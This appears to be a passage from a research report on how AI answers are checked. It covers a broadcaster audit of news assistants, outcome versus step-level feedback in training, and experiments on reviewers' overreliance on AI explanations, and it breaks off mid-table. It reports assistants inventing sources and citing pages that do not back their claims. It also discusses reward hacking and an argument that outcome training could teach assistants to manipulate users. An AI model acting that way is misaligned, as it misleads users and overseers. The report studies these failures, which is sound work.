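For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC and European Broadcasting Union, 2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They evaluated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and rated each as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. The criteria included whether the facts were accurate and whether the cited sources supported the claims.

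They found significant sourcing issues in 31 per cent of answers and significant accuracy issues in 20 per cent. Even if every answer with an accuracy issue also had a sourcing issue, 11 per cent of answers had significant sourcing issues but no significant accuracy issues, and a reviewer who checked only the facts would have passed them.

Each of the four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 per cent of its answers, so a fact-checker looking only at accuracy would have rated them about equal. But Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72 per cent of its answers, against 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. At least half of Gemini's answers therefore had a significant sourcing issue without a significant accuracy issue. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant sourcing issues falls from 31 to 18 per cent.

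The journalists' wording may have made Gemini look worse. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini may have named those sources without using them. In 54 per cent of its answers, it credited material to a broadcaster or other outlet but linked elsewhere or gave no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4 per cent of its answers. One answer to the Canadian broadcaster CBC attributed its main points to CBC News but listed five sources, none from CBC.

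The broadcasters also had a stake in the result. They want AI companies to change how they use news, and CBC/Radio-Canada was suing OpenAI over copyright. DW (2025), the German broadcaster, says the journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer. That helps prevent them from favouring one assistant over another, but they could still have judged all the assistants too harshly.

The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two rounds. Significant sourcing issues fell from 27 to 10 per cent for Copilot but stayed at about 47 per cent for Gemini. The first round used paid versions of some assistants, so the comparison is rough. All these figures are more than a year old.

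### Three ways a source can fail

A figure like 31 per cent combines failures that need different checks. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, separates them by whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

Sources that don't exist are the easiest to catch, because anyone can open the link or search for the title. Even so, lawyers have filed AI-invented cases in court. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all invented plausible links to pages that had never existed, sometimes on the broadcasters' own websites, and Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted an article. How often models invent sources depends on the set-up. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of references in neurocritical care, tested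 models that couldn't retrieve documents and says its results don't reflect systems set up for better performance.

An AI answer may cite a real source that doesn't contain the claim. Perplexity wrote that a news programme from the German broadcaster ARD "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal", but the cited page contains no such description. When ChatGPT gave detailed figures on China's exports, a Swiss journalist couldn't find many of them in either cited source. Finland's Yle called references like these "ceremonial citations", because they give an impression of research without supporting the text. To catch them, a reviewer has to open each source and compare it with the claim it is cited for, as with the maintenance figure in the van brief.

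In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers checked whether each cited source existed and whether it contained the relevant information. They found real sources that lacked the information, but also links that led to a different source from the one named, where the information did appear. The broader SourceCheckup study checked whether cited sources backed the medical statements in AI answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the study found that a working link didn't guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the system had retrieved documents before answering.

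The hardest failure to catch is a source that says what the AI system claims but shouldn't be trusted on it. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity based part of an answer about why people hate Tesla on a satirical column, with nothing to show that it was satire. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech website that the army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. A reviewer who only matches claims with sources could miss all three problems. Noticing an old date takes some care, but recognising satire or knowing a website's reputation takes the kind of knowledge a domain expert has.

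Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 per cent of its answers. Those answers may well be true, but a reviewer has to find the evidence for them from scratch.

### Assumptions

None of these audits gives a separate rate for faulty assumptions. Jin's marking guide lists "assumptions not clearly supported by the image or medical knowledge", but only as one of several reasons to mark the reasoning as partially correct. Guo and colleagues have a category for circular reasoning, in which a proof relies on its own conclusion, but none for other assumptions. The broadcasters' criteria don't include assumptions.

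This is partly because exam questions usually include the facts needed for one right answer, which leaves little to assume. Some do not, such as the metal fatigue question that Yeadon and colleagues found to depend on an unstated number of load cycles. A request for advice on a van fleet leaves far more to assume. Audits of exam answers therefore probably understate how often experts would find something wrong if they questioned the assumptions behind everyday work.

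The news answers also contain faulty assumptions, but these were counted under other headings. Several assistants named Francis as pope in late May 2025, more than a month after he died. Copilot did so in the same answer that gave the date of his death. An assistant that repeats an old article is in effect assuming that nothing has changed since. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. This conclusion assumes that the broadcaster would have reported the salute and that Perplexity would have found the report.

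A dedicated audit could ask experts to list the assumptions a question requires before they see the AI system's answer. They could then count how many assumptions the answer states, how many it makes without stating them and how many are wrong. Experts who start from the answer are more likely to overlook what it leaves out.

### Does a flawed step matter if the answer is right?

People often need only the result. A patient with the right diagnosis can get the right treatment even if the model miscounted the scans, and an engineer who can test a number directly doesn't need a proof of it. The written reasoning may not be what produced the answer, so the flaw could be only in the explanation. People also reach right answers for poor reasons. Jin and colleagues plan to examine the physicians' own reasoning on the quiz but haven't yet, so nobody knows whether the model's 35.5 per cent rate of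 flawed reasoning is worse than a doctor's.

This defence relies on knowing that the answer is right, which the auditors did because they had the official answers. A council with a brief about vans has no official answer, so for its reviewer a flawed step is evidence that the answer may be wrong. In Liévin's sample, only two of the 31 chains with a reasoning error led to the right answer, compared with 14 of the 19 without one. The link is weaker in the olympiad solutions. All 58 sound solutions had the right answer, as they must if every step is valid, but so did 59 of the 88 flawed ones (67 per cent). A flawed step is a weaker warning with a stronger model, but it still gives a reviewer reason to doubt the answer.

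A faulty method that gives a right answer can also fail the next time, as the shortcut in the fly laboratory might have. None of the models' solutions to the International Mathematical Olympiad problems was sound, and their methods gave 13 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Someone who saw only the 13 right answers might trust the same methods on the next problem.

Sometimes the reader needs the reasoning itself. A doctor might use an AI explanation to decide which other conditions to rule out. An explanation that fails to exclude Argyll Robertson pupil is a poor guide for that decision, even if the quiz answer is right. A false citation can also harm a third party. In separate BBC research, 42 per cent of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

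A flawed step does little harm when someone has confirmed the answer independently and nobody will use the argument again. Exam questions meet both conditions more often than paid work does. Organisations tend to ask for analysis when they don't have the answer, and they often reuse the analysis.

AI solutions can also be reused as training examples. A developer who kept only those with the right answer would have kept all 117 from the competition problems, 59 of them flawed. Guo and colleagues warn that later models could learn the flawed reasoning from such examples. They didn't test this, since they didn't compare a model trained on the flawed solutions with one trained on sound ones.

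## Training experiments: feedback on answers versus feedback on steps

Several research teams have trained some models with feedback on answers and others with feedback on steps, then compared the models' reasoning. Most of this work is in mathematics, where software can easily check answers.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

A model in training can produce far more output than people can review, so developers collect verdicts on a sample and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the verdicts on the rest. An outcome reward model learns from one label per solution, usually whether the final answer matches a reference answer, and gives each new solution a single score. A process reward model learns from a label on each step and scores every step. Where reference answers exist, software can also reward matching answers directly, without a reward model.

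Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to the same problem and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the model that writes the solutions so that high-scoring ones become more likely.

Suppose a depot has 40 vans, a quarter of them are electric, and each electric van needs 30 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night. The depot needs 300 kWh. A model writes three solutions:

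| Solution | Steps | Reward for the answer | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A quarter of 40 is 10. 10 × 30 = 300. | 1 | Right, right |
| B | A quarter of 40 is 20. Two vans share a charger, so count 10. 10 × 30 = 300. | 1 | Wrong, wrong, right |
| C | A quarter of 40 is 10. 10 × 30 = 330. | 0 | Right, wrong |

Solution B doubles the number of vans by mistake, then halves it with a rule about chargers that isn't in the question. The two errors cancel, so outcome supervision rewards B as much as A. Solution C uses the right method but makes one slip, so it gets no reward. A model trained this way could learn the charger rule, which will produce a wrong answer whenever the model gets the first step right.

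A good process reward model might assign each step a probability of being right: 0.95 and 0.95 for A; 0.05, 0.10 and 0.95 for B; and 0.95 and 0.05 for C. Multiplying these gives overall scores of about 0.90 for A, 0.005 for B and 0.05 for C. The step scores also show where B and C went wrong.

### School arithmetic, 2022

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often human raters found at least one wrong step.

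The researchers trained all their models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. One version learned only from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions step by step, which the researchers count as process supervision. Each version then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

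| What the model learned from | What chose among the 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3 per cent | 11.4 per cent |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6 per cent | 12.4 per cent |
| Human-written steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8 per cent | 4.4 per cent |
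| Human-written steps | Process reward model | 14.1 per cent | 3.5 per cent |
| Human-written steps, then reinforcement learning on outcome scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7 per cent | 3.4 per cent |
| Human-written steps, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Process reward model | 12.9 per cent | 3.8 per cent |

Feedback on answers produced nearly as many right answers as feedback on steps and needed much less labelling, at one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for a written solution. But the reasoning behind those answers was worse. One solution from the model trained with answer feedback contained the line "there are 2 days in a day" and still gave the right number of face masks.

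The abstract's best-known result, a fall in reasoning errors from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent, compares two different models trained in different ways, so it does not isolate the benefit of process supervision. The 14.0 per cent comes from earlier work on PaLM-540B, a larger model that had seen a few worked examples in its prompt but had no further training on such problems. The 3.4 per cent comes from the 70-billion-parameter model after it had been trained to imitate human solutions and then trained against an outcome reward model.

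Uesato and colleagues report that 12.4 per cent of right answers had a wrong step for the best model trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8 per cent for the best process-based method. But their full results include a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on right answers. When an outcome reward model chose among its answers, only 3.7 per cent of the right ones had a wrong step. The 12.4 per cent therefore describes models that never learned from human-written steps. Those steps seem to have mattered more than the kind of reward that came afterwards.

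The raters also disagreed a great deal. The 12.4 per cent is an average across raters. It would be 2.1 per cent if both raters had to find an error and 22.8 per cent if one was enough.

The outcome reward model did surprisingly well at choosing sound solutions. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 per cent. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They caution that the result may depend on the subject, because in school arithmetic a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. In the olympiad audit, two-thirds of the flawed solutions had the right answer, so an outcome reward model may judge reasoning less reliably on harder problems.

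Sound reasoning also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the process-trained system could decline the 30 per cent of questions with the lowest scores, its error rate on the questions it answered fell fivefold, from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent, compared with a threefold fall for the answer-trained system.

### Competition problems, 2023

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder problems from the MATH dataset. They tested the reward models only on choosing among solutions, and didn't use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

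People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For training, the researchers used labels only up to the first wrong step. Compared with a single verdict on the whole solution, the step labels therefore add only the location of the first mistake, if there is one.

Labelling obvious mistakes would have improved the process reward model little, so Lightman and colleagues selected solutions for labelling that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current version of the model. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that a label on a solution chosen this way was about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a random one.

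For the main test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The process reward model chose one with the right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4 per cent, and a majority vote for 69.6 per cent. The gap grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the kind of label may not explain the whole gap. The outcome model's training set was about ten times as large and consisted of random samples. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, which they labelled with the large process reward model instead of human labellers. Step labels worked best, followed by a single label from the large model for the whole solution, then a check of the final answer. This ranking separates two benefits of checking the reasoning. Whole-solution labels remove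 credit for answers that are right by luck, and step labels also show where the error is.

On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model again did better, scoring 72.9 per cent against the outcome reward model's 63.8 per cent. Software graded the MATH results by final answer alone, so the 78.2 per cent score doesn't measure how many of the chosen solutions had sound reasoning. OpenAI described the result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, and said it was unknown whether this would hold outside mathematics.

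### Step labels without people

Labelling 800,000 steps by hand is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to generate the labels automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method, used in a system called Math-Shepherd. Software cuts a solution off after a step, has a model finish it many times, and counts how often the model reaches the right answer. *AutoPSV* (2024) instead uses a model trained with feedback on answers to score each partial solution, and treats a large enough drop in the score as a sign of a faulty step.

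Both methods measure whether a step helps to reach the answer, not whether it is true. In solution B, most continuations from "a quarter of 40 is 20" would end at 600 kWh, so the first step would get a low score. But the invented charger rule brings the count back to 10, so the second step would probably score well. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) also criticises such methods for inferring the quality of steps from final outcomes. It instead uses symbolic verification to construct faulty chains of reasoning whose first error is known in advance.

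*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) derives step labels from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialised subnetworks. The method turns the model's confidence in this routing into a score for each step. A reward model trained on these scores finds the weakest step in a solution, and the solver rewrites the solution from that step onward. This needs no human labels, but the model can be confident about a step that is wrong.

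Automatic step scores can also mislead reinforcement learning when developers add them up. Suppose a task has two possible routes, each with two steps, and each step's score is the model's expected final mark after that step. On one route, the expected mark is 0.8 after the first step, and the final mark is the same. On the other, the expected mark is only 0.3 after the first step, because the model usually makes a mistake next, but the right second step earns the full mark of 1. The scores add up to 1.6 for the worse route and 1.3 for the better one. If each step is instead scored by the change in the expected mark, the better route gets the higher total, because the total depends only on the final mark.

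*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that rewarding the expected result can favour the wrong behaviour, while rewarding improvement over what the model would normally achieve preserves the best behaviour. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more general condition. Training on step rewards is safe for the final outcome only if the best action always has a higher total reward than any inferior one.

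Process reward models also typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, according to findings by Zheng and colleagues cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). They did worse than general language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step. Zheng's team built ProcessBench, one of two well-known tests of step checking, along with PRMBench. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) still describes finding the first error as difficult.

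### DeepSeek-R1 and the return to answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could become much better at mathematics without feedback on its reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model, R1-Zero, received rewards for correct final answers, for code that passed tests and for following a set format, while nobody judged its reasoning. During training, its score on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and a vote among its answers raised this to 86.7 per cent.

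The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. The training algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. For the three depot solutions, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, this gives +0.71 for A and B and −1.41 for C. Training would reinforce A and B equally and make C less likely, including its correct first step.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce output that scores well without being good. Retraining the reward models would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. The concern about reward hacking applies to outcome reward models as well as process reward models. It supports using checks that a model can't easily fool, and in mathematics the available check happens to be on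 answers.

DeepSeek also left the reasoning alone because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero learned to check its own work and try other approaches without being shown how, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek gave the released R1 model additional training, including examples of readable reasoning and a reward for sticking to one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance.

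R1-Zero's scores show that a model can become very good at reaching correct answers without feedback on its steps. The scores don't measure whether those steps are sound, and the olympiad audit, which included the released R1, gives reason to doubt that they are.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that the effect of answer-only feedback on reasoning varies between models. It trained models to judge solutions using only answer labels, then tested whether they could find faulty steps. A model trained partly on DeepSeek-R1's output improved at both. Another, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly became better at judging answers but later became worse at finding errors on ProcessBench, a decline that tracking only the first skill would have missed.

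Other researchers are trying to combine the two signals. *VeriGate* (2026) keeps the answer check, which is reliable but gives no information about individual steps, and adds step scores to the algorithm that DeepSeek used. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that answer rewards can teach a model shortcuts such as memorised patterns, and that step rewards can make training unstable and encourage needlessly long reasoning.

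### Judging whole proofs

Answer feedback can't train a model to write proofs, because a proof often has no separate final answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a later DeepSeek project, Shao, Luo and colleagues (November 2025) returned to judging the reasoning. They noted that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and approved proofs with obvious flaws.

Mathematical experts scored a sample of AI-written proofs, giving 1 to proofs that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to those with fatal flaws. A verifier model was then trained to list a proof's faults and score it, with a higher reward the closer its score was to the expert's. The experts gave one score to the whole proof, so this isn't process supervision in the strict sense. But the score depended on the argument, which makes it closer to full review than to answer review.

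Under this design, a verifier that matched the experts' score of 0 for a proof earned the full reward even if the faults it listed didn't exist. Experts therefore also marked the verifier's lists of faults, and the team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those marks. Once the verifier's reward also depended on the meta-verifier's marks, the average quality of its analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. Because the meta-verifier was also used in the training, this result is weaker evidence of improvement than a fresh check by experts would be.

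Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that wrote proofs. About a quarter of the model's reward depended on how well it assessed its own work, so it scored higher for admitting a flaw than for hiding it. In the last two rounds of training, software replaced the human labellers. It generated many analyses of each proof, had the model check whether the reported faults were real, and gave full marks to proofs with no confirmed faults. The team says these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every analysis misses the same fault, a flawed proof gets full marks and goes into the training data.

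The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a US undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs. The system used a lot of computation. For each problem, it kept 64 candidate proofs, began with 64 analyses of each proof, and revised the proofs for up to 16 rounds. These results show that a system trained on judgements of reasoning can write rigorous proofs, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback rather than from the extra computation or a better base model.

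### Rubrics where there is no answer key

Work such as the van brief has neither a reference answer nor a proof to mark. Developers can instead reward a model according to a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Suppose a rubric for the brief gave equal weight to a suitable recommendation, figures that match their sources, stated assumptions and correct arithmetic. The brief would meet only the first criterion and score 0.25, whereas a manager who approved the recommendation would in effect give it 1.

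*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that checking an answer against a reference is a rubric with one criterion. Rubrics can therefore add to answer checks as well as replace them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes one project that used answer checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and got better results than with either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematics that an answer check would have accepted.

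*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using domain experts' rubrics to give AI agents more frequent feedback than a single reward at the end. *BioPRM* (2026) extends step checking to biological protocols, with a verdict on each step, a label for the type of error and a separate verdict on the whole protocol.

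Like a test, a rubric covers only the errors its writers thought of. A rubric can easily include "states its assumptions", but a judge who doesn't know the fleet may still miss the charging assumption.

### Can answer labels replace step labels?

Jia and colleagues argue that outcome supervision needs little more data than process supervision, at least in theory. In their model, every step has a true reward, and the outcome label is the sum of those rewards. A learner can look for step rewards whose sums match the labels, then train as if it had received step feedback all along. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of any new way of solving problems is at most of the order of

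H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of labelled solutions, |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage: how much more often the new method reaches a given step than the method that produced the data.

C compares single steps, which is surprising because earlier analyses suggested that outcome supervision would need enough data to cover whole sequences. Suppose the new method is twice as likely to take each of ten particular steps, and the situation at each step doesn't depend on the earlier choices. Each step is then twice as common, but the whole sequence is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as common. The theorem removes that exponential data requirement, though the number of solutions needed to guarantee a given accuracy still grows with the cube of H.

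The theorem's assumptions leave out much of what makes answer review unreliable. A check of the final answer doesn't measure the total quality of the steps, so Solution B gets full marks even though two of its three steps are wrong. If the true rewards represent sound reasoning, B's label is false and the theorem doesn't apply. If they represent only reaching the right answer, the theorem applies but doesn't show that the reasoning is sound.

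Coverage is also a problem for text. The theorem helps when many solutions pass through the same situation. When each token a language model writes counts as a step, the situation includes everything written so far, so different solutions rarely share one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps is then essentially the same as coverage of whole sequences. The guarantee also requires data collected in advance, whereas reinforcement learning usually generates new solutions as the model changes.

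*The Critical Horizon* (2026) considers a learner that sees only outcomes. Such a learner can tell a sound step from a faulty one only if the two lead to different results. If both lead to the right answer equally often, more outcome labels won't help. The paper also defines a compromise in which reviewers label every k-th step, which costs less than labelling them all.

### The case for each kind of feedback

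Outcome supervision costs less than process supervision because it needs fewer labels, and those labels are hard to dispute when there is a reliable reference answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an AI compliance assistant that needs 12 steps of legal reasoning to reach a verdict. Process supervision requires 12 labels per case, compared with one for outcome supervision. Outcome feedback also lets a model find methods that its reviewers wouldn't have thought of or might have marked down. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where developers can reward a layout for its measured area and power use, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

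Process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, shows where a solution went wrong. It gives credit for the sound steps in a failed attempt, but not for faulty steps that happen to reach the right answer. It can also work when nobody knows the answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* recommends outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. By that rule, solutions written for a student who needs the explanation should get process feedback, because a correct final number is not a complete measure of success.

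Uesato and colleagues also make a safety argument, which they haven't tested. An assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If reviewers instead judge each action on its merits, an action gets no extra reward for later changing users' preferences, so training doesn't encourage this manipulation.

They expect feedback on answers and feedback on steps to differ more outside mathematics. A wrong step in a calculation usually makes the right answer less likely, so even feedback on answers discourages wrong steps to some extent. But when success is measured by user satisfaction, a model can improve its score by manipulating the user, and feedback on answers would then reinforce the manipulation.

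## Reviewer experiments: what people catch when shown answers, explanations or sources

An audit can show which flaws an answer contains, but not how many an ordinary reviewer would notice or whether an explanation or sources would help. To test this, researchers gave groups of people the same kinds of AI answers with different supporting material. Most participants were paid online workers, not domain experts.

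Overall accuracy can mislead in these experiments. If an AI system is right 80 per cent of the time and its explanations persuade reviewers to accept every answer, the reviewers score 80 per cent without catching an error. Measuring accuracy separately for the AI system's right and wrong answers is more useful, because accuracy on the wrong answers is the share of errors that reviewers catch.

### Explanations or source passages

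Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people in five groups of 16 each judge whether 20 claims based on Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. One group saw only the claim. Another also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. A third saw the claim with a short explanation in which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), working from the same ten paragraphs, gave its verdict and reasons.

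| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59 per cent | 61 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Claim and paragraphs | 73 per cent | 79 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Claim and explanation | 74 per cent | 87 per cent | 35 per cent |

People who read the explanations took 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for those who read the paragraphs, and were about as accurate overall. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had seen only the claim. They would have scored higher by accepting every verdict, because ChatGPT was right on 78 per cent of the claims. They also spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Participants often agreed with ChatGPT because the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or because they knew nothing about the subject.

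The other two groups each received a possible remedy for overreliance. One saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, and the other saw the paragraphs together with the explanation. Both remedies reduced overreliance, but neither group was more accurate than the people who saw only the paragraphs.

On these figures, explanations lead to more correct judgements than the paragraphs only if the AI system is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. Compared with the paragraphs, explanations raise reviewers' accuracy by 8 percentage points when ChatGPT is right and lower it by 19 when it is wrong. This calculation treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. An organisation that worries more about missed errors would prefer the paragraphs even with a more accurate AI system, if it had the extra time.

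Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in a larger experiment. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta, an AI system the researchers had invented, answered every question. Half of its answers were wrong, though participants didn't know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers told participants not to search the web themselves.

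| What came with the answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Minutes per question (right, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 per cent | 21.8 per cent | 1.05, 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2 per cent | 17.2 per cent | 1.08, 1.05 |
| Links to sources | 73.4 per cent | 31.8 per cent | 1.24, 1.39 |
| Both | 79.9 per cent | 23.1 per cent | 1.30, 1.44 |

The low scores on wrong answers partly result from the design. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one. The differences between rows are more informative. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links raised scores in both cases, but adding an explanation removed most of the gain on wrong answers.

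An explanation can also reveal an error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that Brazil had more than two-thirds of the continent's population, then gave figures of about 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People rejected only 30 per cent of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 17 per cent when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, so those questions may have been easier anyway.

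### Links that few people open

Participants opened at least one of Theta's links in only 22 to 28 per cent of cases, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. People who opened a link spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who opened no links. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference. Even people who opened a link usually answered incorrectly when Theta was wrong, although the sources were mostly accurate and relevant.

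Some participants judged answers by whether they included links. In their comments, 29 people said they had rejected an answer because it had no sources, and others found answers with sources more credible. The presence of links is a poor sign of quality when an AI system adds them to every answer, and the audit of news assistants found many citations that didn't support the text.

People look at sources much more when the text is already in front of them. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), *Show me the evidence*, 208 people each assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they could click boxes in the same window to reveal two evidence documents. Only three people never opened a document, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim.

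All participants saw the AI system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of what made the system more or less certain. Both explanations included quotations from the documents and identified the source of each quotation. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

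| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 per cent | 35.5 per cent |
| Of the verdict | 76.1 per cent | 39.5 per cent |
| Of the certainty | 71.4 per cent | 32.1 per cent |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance, so these explanations didn't measurably increase overreliance. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations tied closely to the evidence make mistakes easier to spot. However, every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. It was also sized to detect medium effects, so a small increase in overreliance could have gone unnoticed. Asking for more research had no downside for participants, whereas at work it could mean a missed deadline.

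The explanations replaced some of the reading. 83 per cent of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those with one. Reviewers who can easily open a source still have to judge whether to trust it. The researchers had hidden the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

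An organisation can have people review only the cases where an AI checker is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used the majority label as the reference answer.

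The AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training, divides a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its view of each claim and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times for each sentence. Software discards attempts in the wrong format, which leaves about 33 on average. The checker's final verdict is the most common one among these, and its confidence is the share of them that gave that verdict.

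The routing rule accepts the AI verdict if confidence is above 0.62 and otherwise sends the sentence to people. If 21 of 33 attempts agree, confidence is 0.64 and the AI verdict stands. If only 20 agree, confidence is 0.61 and people decide. The rule sent 280 sentences, about 15 per cent of the total, to people.

The AI checker was right on 87.7 per cent of the whole set. The 475 people who rated the sentences without help were individually right 75.1 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6 per cent of the time, or 84.7 per cent according to an appendix, both below the checker's score. But on the 280 doubtful sentences, the majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the checker 60.5 per cent. Using people's verdicts instead of the checker's on those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

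Routing, like answer review, leaves some errors unreviewed. The AI checker gave about 236 wrong verdicts, and people saw about 111 of them, among the 280 sentences they reviewed. The other 125 passed without human review because the checker was confident in them. Even perfect human raters could have raised accuracy to only about 93.5 per cent. The rule also depends on a confidence score that tracks accuracy, which this one did fairly well. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

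### Nine kinds of help

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI checker's output could help people judge the sentences that were difficult for the checker. They divided new sessions among ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without help. Eight saw different selections from the checker's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last saw a "debate" consisting of one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

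| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | When the AI checker was right | When the AI checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3 per cent | 71.3 per cent | 61.5 per cent |
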